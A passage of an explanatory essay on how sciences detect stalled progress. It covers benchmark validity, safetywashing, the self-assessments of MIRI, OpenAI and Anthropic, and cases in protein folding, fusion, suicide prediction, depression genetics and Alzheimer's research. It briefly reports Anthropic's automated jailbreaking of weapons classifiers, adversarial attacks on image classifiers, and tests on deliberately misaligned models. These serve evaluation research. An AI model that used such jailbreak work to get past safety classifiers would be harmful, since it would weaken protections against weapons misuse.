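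Biologists want such models mainly for gene pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The additive baseline cannot identify any of these pairs, yet it did better overall than the models. The models were no better at identifying them than a baseline that predicted no change at all. For single genes missing from the training data, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average response to the other changes.

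Later in 2025, Henry Miller and colleagues replied that the scores were part of the problem. Most genes barely respond to any one change, so predicting the average gives a small error even though it gives a biologist no information. Deep-learning models beat such baselines on measures that Miller and colleagues had calibrated to separate good predictions from uninformative ones. This is a reasonable objection to some of the comparisons, but it is less clear that it helps against the additive baseline, which gives a different prediction for each pair. It is still unclear whether these models will turn out like BERT or like the earlier neural rankers, but the field had the argument within a few years rather than after a decade.

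### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

None of these audits checked whether the test measured the right thing. Average precision on a TREC collection is fairly close to what search engine users want. But language model benchmarks are often named after broader abilities, such as "reasoning", and a model could make real gains on a reasoning benchmark without getting better at what most people would call reasoning.

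Psychologists call this *construct validity*, meaning how far a test score supports claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. Meehl, the critic of soft psychology, co-wrote a founding paper on the idea in 1955. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models. They searched 46,114 conference papers for new benchmarks, used a language model to help narrow these down, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445.

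About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. On a test with 500 questions, a model that gets 90% right has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead over another model may be luck.

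The reviewers often had to use judgement. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern.

Bean and colleagues point out that when a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators, its numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and a good score may not carry over to larger numbers. They consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of such problems. But models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original questions or close variants were in the training data. Part of the rise in GSM8K scores was therefore not progress in mathematics.

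Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) also checked benchmarks statistically in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight with unusable results. They reasoned that two reasoning tests should rank the models in a similar order, and that a reasoning test and a knowledge test should agree less.

The reasoning tests ranked models similarly to one another, but their rankings matched those of the knowledge tests about as well. Rankings from different safety benchmarks often matched only weakly, and one benchmark for social bias ranked models more like a reasoning test. Desai and colleagues also looked at how each benchmark scores answers, for example by multiple choice or by asking another language model to judge. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

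This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge tests measure the same thing. In a school, older children tend to do better at both reading and running because they are older. Larger and better-trained models may likewise be better at everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. The effect of the format is more worrying for anyone tracking progress, since a field could appear to advance in reasoning when its models had mostly become better at getting high scores from a particular kind of judge.

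### A high ceiling and a lower floor

A valid test can still hide something important if it reports only an average or the best of several attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

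The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, measured each model's ceiling, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in four attempts, and its floor, the share it answered correctly every time across repeated attempts and variants of the question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and had a ceiling of 100%, but their floor averaged 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

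Some of this gap is simple arithmetic. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each of four questions right, it will almost certainly get at least one right, but it will get all four right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). Reporting the floor is still useful, because few people do this calculation when they read that a model scored 97%, and someone automating a long series of easy steps needs every step to work.

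Questions about what is in a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. A researcher who saw only the single-try scores would have little idea that visual perception was the main remaining problem.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original question for each family and kept it only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would surprise people. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means that a floor of 85.8% is not an estimate of how often a model will answer an ordinary user wrongly. That estimate would require a random sample of the easy requests people actually make.

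## How have AI safety agendas judged their own progress?

AI safety researchers often can't check whether their solutions work, because many of them want to control systems far more capable than any that exist. Some have relied on their own sense of progress, and others have set deadlines, kept leaderboards or published lists of goals.

### MIRI's verdict on itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to work on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. From 2013 its main agenda, Agent Foundations, used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner should work, for example how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove.

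In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy tried to assess the progress of MIRI's research. Eight outside academics and four technical advisors, including Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed papers on five recent results that MIRI had chosen, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours on the agenda. They found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

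MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was right, the review was weak evidence of MIRI's progress. But one of the papers did impress its outside reviewer, so reviewers could recognise at least technical skill. Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. This may be because people need a lot of background to appreciate the work, or because those who like it spend longer thinking about it.

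Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000. A year later it recommended $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*. An outside machine learning researcher's very favourable review of one MIRI result had helped to change its mind, which suggests that it had little other evidence.

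MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls the aim of its research "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where people can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Its example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can reason about clearly using concepts developed since. Such progress is real but much easier to recognise afterwards. MIRI admitted that for the moment people would have to judge its progress "mostly via abstract arguments". It had also stopped publishing most new research by default, so outsiders couldn't read many of those arguments.

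By then MIRI had started new projects to find an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks, one that would produce systems people could understand. In 2018 none of the staff involved expected this research "to die soon". In 2019 they felt they were making steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020 the executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep focusing on it.

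Part of the reason was that Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AI might match human abilities in general. This gave MIRI the time limit that Feyerabend said Lakatos's account lacked, though MIRI's leaders had to estimate both the deadline and their own pace. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure so plainly. But outsiders haven't seen the research, so they can't tell which explanation is right, and another group could repeat the mistake.

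In January 2024 MIRI announced a turn toward policy, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as its new top priority. It now hoped that governments would agree to halt the development of AI smarter than people. MIRI wrote that the field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed. The new evidence it cited was about other things:

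- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected human-level general AI in nine years.
- The public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected.

MIRI was comparing research and policy as ways to reach the same goal, and it had become less hopeful about research and more hopeful about policy. That is a sensible reason to switch, but it isn't a new test of whether alignment research works. One staff member disagreed and thought MIRI could contribute more through research, especially technical work that regulators could use in safety standards.

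### A four-year deadline that nobody reached

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set a much more specific goal of solving the "core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", with superintelligence meaning AI much smarter than people. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use many copies of it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

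In a footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This is a rough measure, since OpenAI didn't say how much of the community it had to convince. Leike gave more detail in a podcast interview, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He said that by mid-2025 the team would want to know which techniques could make its automated researcher trustworthy, with mostly engineering left to do, and by mid-2026 it would want the researcher to be nearly finished. If AI models weren't yet capable enough, the project could take longer, since the problem would also be less urgent. If the team failed for other reasons, it would have to tell the public.

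Leike also worried that nobody would know how well aligned a system was. He imagined a company that could earn a billion dollars a week from a new model while a few experts kept asking for another week of tests. His answer was better measurement, and he wanted independent auditors to do some of it because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. The 20% was the only exact number in the plan, but it was too vague to check because, according to one of them, the company had never explained how to calculate it. It could have meant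 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year.

OpenAI's team lasted about ten months and closed a year before its first milestone. A team can lose its leaders and its budget whether or not its research is going well, so the closure is almost no evidence of whether four years was enough. It is better evidence about the company's support for the work. OpenAI had also expected other teams to contribute, so the closure doesn't by itself cancel the mid-2027 deadline, which hasn't passed. But the two people who signed the announcement have left, and the public will learn from a missed deadline only if someone is still willing to report it.

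### A strict leaderboard for a narrow problem

Researchers who study the *robustness* of image classifiers had a measure of progress, which MIRI and OpenAI lacked. An attacker can often make a classifier mistake a frog for a truck by changing each pixel by an amount that a person would barely notice. The leaderboard RobustBench limits the size of these changes, for instance to 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value, and tests every defence with the same strong set of attacks. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that a classifier still gets right under these attacks.

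On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the best accuracy under adversarial attack has risen slowly, by roughly two and a half points a year. *Adversarial Robustness*, a page on the benchmark-tracking website CodeSOTA, lists 66.1% for a model from 2021 and 71.1% for one from 2023. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% in 2024. A copy of the leaderboard that Carlini used to test language models shows that the 2023 leader got 93.3% of unaltered images right, so the attacks still lowered its accuracy by 22 points. Its designers also trained it on 50 million extra synthetic images, which suggests that better data contributed to the gain.

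Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that people would do no better, because some attacks change a small picture so much that it no longer matches its label. Anyone following this leaderboard could therefore see the current accuracy, how fast it was improving and where it would probably level off.

The leaderboard accurately showed slow progress, but researchers in the field doubted that its score mattered much for security. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that real attackers rarely need to keep their changes invisible. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, write over it or use a different picture. In 2025 Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues added that after a decade the field hadn't solved even the toy problem of resisting invisible changes, and had moved on to attacks on language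 models, which are harder to define and measure.

### Separating safety from general ability

A different fault of many safety benchmarks for language models is that scores can rise just because the models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is.

They began with 12 ordinary tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. They rescaled each test so that the average model scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1. This stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating the others. Then they combined the 12 results into one number for each model:

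capability score = w₁ × (test 1) + w₂ × (test 2) + … + w₁₂ × (test 12)

The weights w come from *principal component analysis*, which looks at all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1 and finds the one that spreads the models' combined scores out most. This set is called the *first principal component*. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, all the weights will be positive and the combined score will be close to a plain average.

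This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests. That is about what one would expect from how strongly the tests agree. If every pair of b tests has the same correlation r, the first component captures

(1 + (b − 1)r) / b

of the variation. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between the ability tests, and with b = 12 the formula gives 0.70. On the resulting scale, Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

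Next they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, turned the scores around where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the *Spearman correlation* with the capability score. This compares only the order of the models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and the correlation is

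1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.80

They did the same with the computing power used to train each model, for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
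| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capability score. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with it more strongly than the ability tests correlated with one another on average. Suppose a company releases a larger model with a new honesty technique, and its TruthfulQA score rises by ten points. The larger size alone might explain the gain, so the score can't show whether the technique had any effect. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents such a gain as safety progress. They think it can happen without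 bad faith, for instance because people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research.

The company could fix this by comparing the same model with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues accept that this works but doubt that people will keep doing it. In one area of image recognition, researchers proposed measures that controlled for general ability, and later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the measure. Their example is *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration where lower is better, is the sum of a calibration error and a term that falls as accuracy rises. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, though both are perfectly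 calibrated. Across the language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.20 for the calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Random numbers would have a correlation near zero, so a benchmark also needs evidence that it measures something. The estimates are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related.

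The method can also fail to account for a benchmark's purpose. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had a correlation of 0.78 with capability, and Ren and colleagues conclude that it measures capability. But its designers wanted it for experiments on how people can get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. Those experiments measure how often the people reach the right answer, and a correlation based on the model's own scores doesn't show that. The paper's claim that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" also goes well beyond its evidence. The results show that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability, but they don't show that such arguments are useless for finding risks.

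Ren and colleagues argue that if larger models have fewer misconceptions, safety researchers should leave that problem to the companies making models larger and work on problems that will remain. They add that larger models also know more that could help someone build a weapon, so a rise in truthfulness doesn't mean that total risk has fallen.

Desai and colleagues later found only weak agreement between safety benchmarks. Even after removing the effect of general ability, researchers may therefore not have a single quantity called safety to track.

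### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists separate goals with dates, so it doesn't need a single measure of progress. The company published the first goals in February 2026 and keeps a log of changes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording, so readers can compare each result with what the company promised.

| Goal | Original date | Reported outcome |
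|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March, with no new goal afterwards |
| Choose and start long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| List what an isolated network would need, with costs | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared met 8 July |
| Check that models follow Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October |
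| Match outside experts at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal had the clearest test. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons. It wanted an internal method at least as good as all of these people combined, and said in advance that it had only "moderate confidence" of success. Its automated system then attacked three generations of classifiers on eight questions. The system beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 pairings of classifier and question, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

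The participants are a strong baseline because they had money to gain. But Anthropic both ran and judged the comparison, and the best single attack on each question isn't quite the same as everything the participants found together. The goal is also a proxy, because a system that finds more jailbreaks makes the classifiers safer only if someone then repairs them.

Anthropic announced success on its alignment goal 18 days after the target date and retired the goal the same day. It had promised to keep its public constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, up to date, check a sample of training data against it, and assess its models with interpretability as well as behavioural tests. It reported doing much of this, but it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models "not as extensively as we had intended". The check of training data had found nothing that existing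 reviews missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. It said it would spend more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment.

When a check finds nothing, the data may have been clean or the check may have missed the problems. Anthropic could tell these apart by planting bad examples and counting how many the check catches. Anthropic also wanted interpretability to add a "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", which has to be judged by comparison with behavioural methods. According to the closing update, interpretability has become an important part of the assessments and features in all recent system cards, but the update doesn't state whether interpretability found anything that behavioural tests missed. The roadmap doesn't include a test for Amodei's 2027 goal either.

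Anthropic said it moved the isolated-network date because it had shifted staff and resources to a broader security goal, and because early discussions had made it doubt that such networks were feasible within one or two years. When it declared that project broadly achieved, it said it hadn't focused on the physical security controls in the original plan. In July it also changed the deadline for updating the public constitution from 90 days after an internal revision to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the revision. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new rule can allow a longer delay.

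An outside commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company can change these documents at any time and so "the central principle is trust". This is true, and most of the goals that Anthropic met on time only required it to write or start something. The archive still makes the roadmap more useful than OpenAI's announcement, because anyone can see that Anthropic met its red-teaming goal and dropped its alignment goal as originally written.

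## How did sciences outside AI find out that they had stalled?

Anthropic's archive lets outsiders compare the company's promises with its results, but it covers less than a year. Some older sciences have records that go back decades. Protein structure prediction and nuclear fusion research each had a measure that no single team controlled, so anyone could see when progress slowed. In research on suicide and on the genetics of depression, decades passed before anyone showed that the work had gone wrong. People still disagree about whether Alzheimer's research stalled.

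### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists wanted to calculate it from the order of the amino acids. Researchers could easily fool themselves if they tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew.

In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a contest held every two years that works much like the common tasks in speech recognition. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes other laboratories have just found but not yet released, or are about to find. They publish the amino acid sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to send in predictions. Teams can't tune their methods to the answers because the shapes haven't been released.

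The main score is called GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and count the amino acids that are close to their true positions. They do this for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and average the four percentages. If 20% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 40% within 2, 60% within 4 and 80% within 8, the score is

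(20 + 40 + 60 + 80) / 4 = 50

Moult has said that a prediction scoring about 90 is informally considered as good as an experimental result. Assessors also use other scores, such as the TM-score, which is above 0.5 when the prediction has the right overall fold, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*.

The hardest targets have no known relative whose shape a team could start from. A chart that DeepMind published in 2020 shows that the winning team's median score on these targets stayed at roughly 30 to 40 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold system raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached 87 in 2020. The contest ranks teams by how far they score above the average. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold2 scored two to three times as much as the runner-up by that measure.

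Protein structure prediction improved more during the flat decade than the chart suggests. The targets changed each time, so scores from different years aren't exactly comparable. Methods also improved on easier proteins. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, reported that teams were getting better at building models that improved on the structure of the closest known relative, and that automatic programs were catching up with human experts. CASP also scored an intermediate step, predicting which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. On hard targets, the best team's precision at this rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016, mostly because researchers had learned to use patterns of mutations across related proteins. AlphaFold built on that work. The rise in precision was the best sign that a jump was possible,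 but people who followed only the main score would have missed it.

It is hard to say how much the visible plateau helped. It kept people from claiming to have solved the hard cases, and it may have attracted newcomers who wanted a clearly unsolved problem. But AlphaFold also needed a large public collection of known structures, growing databases of protein sequences and advances in neural networks, which came from elsewhere. The contest helped most clearly at the end, when its blind test convinced most of the field almost immediately that DeepMind, an outsider, had achieved an extraordinary result.

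Whether AlphaFold achieved the field's goal depends on how that goal is stated. *Homology modeling in the time of collective and artificial intelligence* describes the "protein folding problem" as including what controls the speed of folding and why a protein folds into one shape rather than another. AlphaFold predicts the final shape very well but doesn't answer either question.

### Fusion energy

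Fusion researchers want to build power plants that release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot before they fuse. It also has to be dense enough for them to meet often, and to hold its heat long enough for the reactions to pay back the energy spent on heating. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how these requirements fit together. Researchers later combined them into one number, the *triple product*:

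triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

The confinement time measures how slowly heat leaks out. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) collects published values for experiments since the 1950s, and *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) updates the collection. In its best experiment, the American machine TFTR had 6.6 × 10¹⁹ fuel nuclei per cubic metre at 43 keV, or about 500 million °C, and a confinement time of 0.28 seconds. Multiplying the density, the temperature in keV and the confinement time gives 7.9 × 10²⁰.

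TFTR was a *tokamak*, a ring-shaped machine that holds the hot fuel in place with magnetic fields. These are some of the values for tokamaks:

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Compared with 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 160 |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 6,000 |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 30,000 |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 40,000 |
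| 2023 | JET | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 7,000 |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 370,000 |

From 1969 to 1991, the best value doubled about every 18 months. It then rose by another 30%. As of the August 2025 update, TFTR had held the tokamak record for thirty years.

Fusion researchers could see this stall because they had been plotting the triple product for decades. Wurzel and Hsu say people commonly attribute it to cost. Machines that could reach higher values had become extremely expensive, with ITER, an international project in France, costing more than $25 billion. Most of the field was waiting for one large machine, but researchers can't tell from the triple product alone whether a field is waiting for a machine or has run out of ideas.

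Some of the work during those years also had aims that the triple product doesn't measure. JET's experiments in 2021 and 2023 were meant to test long pulses and ways of running ITER. They set records for the total energy released in one experiment, although their triple products were well below JET's values from 1991.

The triple product has technical limits too. Density and confinement time can compensate for each other, but temperature can't compensate for either. The MagLIF experiment recently exceeded 10²¹, which would be about enough to break even in a tokamak at the right temperature, but its fuel was much too cold. In the most successful laser experiments, the triple product even falls as performance improves, because fuel that burns well blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time.

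Wurzel and Hsu therefore stopped using the triple product for the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, after its experiment of August 2021. They now track NIF's *scientific gain*, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the target. NIF's gain first exceeded 1 in December 2022, when it was 1.5, and reached 4.13 in April 2025. Replacing the measure was reasonable here because gain is closer to the goal and harder to achieve.

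Gain is still only a proxy for progress toward a practical power plant. NIF's lasers use roughly 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver about 2 megajoules to the target, so a gain of 4.13 produces fusion energy equal to only about 3% of the electricity used. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant would need a gain of at least 100 if it used lasers, or at least 20 if it used magnets. It would also need affordable parts that survive the radiation, a supply of fuel and public acceptance.

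Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products than tokamaks because they hope these designs will be cheaper to build. Several have already exceeded the triple products of early tokamaks. But Wurzel and Hsu found that many designs improve rapidly at first and slow down as they approach break-even, so rapid early progress is weak evidence that a new design will avoid the same slowdown.

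### Predicting suicide

Psychologists who study risk factors for suicide want to identify people in danger early enough to help them. A typical study follows a group of people for years and tests whether those with some characteristic, such as depression or a previous attempt, are more likely to think about suicide, attempt it or die by it. Over half a century, researchers found many characteristics linked to a higher risk of these outcomes.

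*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 3,428 estimates from 365 studies of these risk factors from the previous 50 years. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and no category of risk factor did much better. Accuracy hadn't improved over the 50 years. Suicidal thoughts and behaviours hadn't become appreciably less common in recent decades either, though many things besides research affect how common they are.

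An invented example shows one way so many positive studies could add up to so little. Suppose that 20,000 people in a population of 100,000 have a characteristic that doubles their yearly risk of suicide from 10 to 20 in 100,000.

| | People | Deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|
| With the characteristic | 20,000 | 4 |
| Without it | 80,000 | 8 |

A large enough study would find, with statistical significance, that this characteristic doubles the risk of suicide. But a doctor who used it to decide whom to watch would have to watch 20,000 people, of whom four would die, and would miss two thirds of the deaths. Researchers had been asking whether a factor was associated with suicide, which was a much easier question than whether doctors could use it to decide whom to help.

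Suicide researchers had also kept studying the same factors, with five broad categories making up nearly 80% of all tests. Few studies examined several factors together. The average study lasted almost ten years, but people often move from thinking about suicide to attempting it within days or hours, as *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* points out. A questionnaire filled in years earlier is unlikely to detect that change.

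This uniformity also limits what we can conclude from the review. Franklin and colleagues say that they could only judge risk factors as researchers had usually studied them, and that those studies rarely came close to testing the main theories of suicide. The poor results may be due more to how the studies were designed than to suicide being unpredictable in principle.

Franklin and colleagues recommended using machine learning to combine many factors, and others have since tried this on medical records and surveys. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* reviews this work. Many of the predictors it lists are familiar, such as depression, hopelessness, drug use and earlier attempts, though a program may combine them better than a person would. Suicide is still hard to predict, even for a good program, because it is rare. According to *Passive Sensing*, a review of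 models that predict suicide attempts and deaths found that in most of them, at most 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. Some researchers are now trying to use phone data to detect changes in risk over hours or days.

The pooled analysis needed no new technology, and someone could have run a smaller version decades earlier. Each study reported its own result, and nobody was responsible for checking whether accuracy was rising.

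### Candidate genes for depression

Depression runs partly in families, so psychiatrists hoped to find genes that raise the risk, which doctors could test for and companies could design drugs around. Reading a whole genome was too expensive in the 1990s, so researchers chose *candidate genes* that seemed biologically relevant. The favourite was 5-HTTLPR, a variant in a gene that helps move the brain chemical serotonin. Common antidepressants act on the same system.

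A 1996 study of about 1,000 people linked 5-HTTLPR, a variant in the serotonin transporter gene, to depression. According to *5-HTTLPR* (2019), a post on the psychiatrist's blog Slate Star Codex, about 450 studies of the variant followed, and most reported positive results. When direct links failed to replicate, a famous 2003 paper proposed that the variant mattered mainly for people who had been through stressful events. Other studies reported that it affected how the brain reacts to faces, how well antidepressants work and how prone people are to nostalgia.

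Warnings came fairly early. One replication failed in 2005, and a pooled analysis in 2009 found no effect. But other pooled analyses did find one, so the warnings may have convinced people only that the question was controversial. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, reported that researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, with few robust findings. Of 26 genes with pooled results, seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two if journals published positive and negative results equally often, but they didn't. In studies from 2000 to 2009 of how genes interact with the environment, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

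In 2019 Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues tested the 18 most studied candidate genes for depression on data from about 620,000 people. They preregistered the analysis, used several definitions of depression and looked for interactions with experiences such as childhood abuse. They found no clear evidence for any of the well-known variants. As a set, the candidate genes were no more related to depression than the other genes used as a control. The researchers did find a very strong link between stressful events and depression in the same data, so their method could detect real effects.

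The main reason for the false results was that samples were too small. The strongest single variant that large studies had found by then raises the odds of depression by only about 4%. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 34,100 people, but the median study of gene–environment interactions had 345. With 345 people, a simple test of that variant would give a positive result about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the variant had no effect. By the odds rule, a positive result should multiply the odds that the effect is real by only 6/5, or 1.2. The multiplier would be even smaller if researchers tried several analyses and published the one that gave a positive result.

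Some researchers had defended candidate genes by arguing that large studies measure depression badly, often with short questionnaires. Border and colleagues examined this and concluded that measurement error was unlikely to explain their results. They didn't test some other claims about these genes, such as the supposed links with insomnia or nostalgia. But most of those claims had seemed plausible because of the link with depression, and they came from the same kind of small study.

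Geneticists had known for years that the candidate-gene approach was flawed, Keller says in CU Boulder's *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019), but researchers in other fields, including psychology, kept publishing. Genetics was a neighbouring field with larger samples and different research habits. The most thorough test came 23 years after the first prominent result, and studies kept appearing after that. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review from June 2026, still discusses possible effects of candidate genes, though it warns that reliable effects are statistically unlikely. Genetic research on depression has meanwhile moved on to scanning whole genomes in very large samples, which has linked many places in the genome to depression, each with a tiny effect.

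### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's researchers want to prevent, stop or slow the disease. For about thirty years their leading theory has been the *amyloid cascade hypothesis*, which holds that a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain and sets off a chain of damage, including tangles of another protein, tau, and eventually the death of nerve cells. The strongest evidence is genetic, because rare mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age.

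Alzheimer's researchers used brain scans to measure how much amyloid a person had, and tests of memory and daily functioning to measure how ill the person was. Drug companies developed antibodies to remove amyloid and compared them with placebos in large trials. Bapineuzumab, solanezumab, crenezumab and gantenerumab all failed to slow the disease convincingly.

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid. The FDA used a procedure that accepts a proxy measure if it is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The drug's two main trials had given conflicting results for patients' symptoms, and the FDA's outside advisers had opposed approval. Biogen, the drug's maker, discontinued it in 2024.

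Critics of the amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease thought its supporters were protecting it from refutation. *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?* (November 2025) cites a study in which more than 60% of people over 85 had significant amyloid but fewer than 10% developed dementia. It argues that supporters responded to such results by adding assumptions, for example that only certain small clumps of amyloid are toxic or that the damage takes decades. Lakatos would have called the theory degenerating if these assumptions predicted nothing new.

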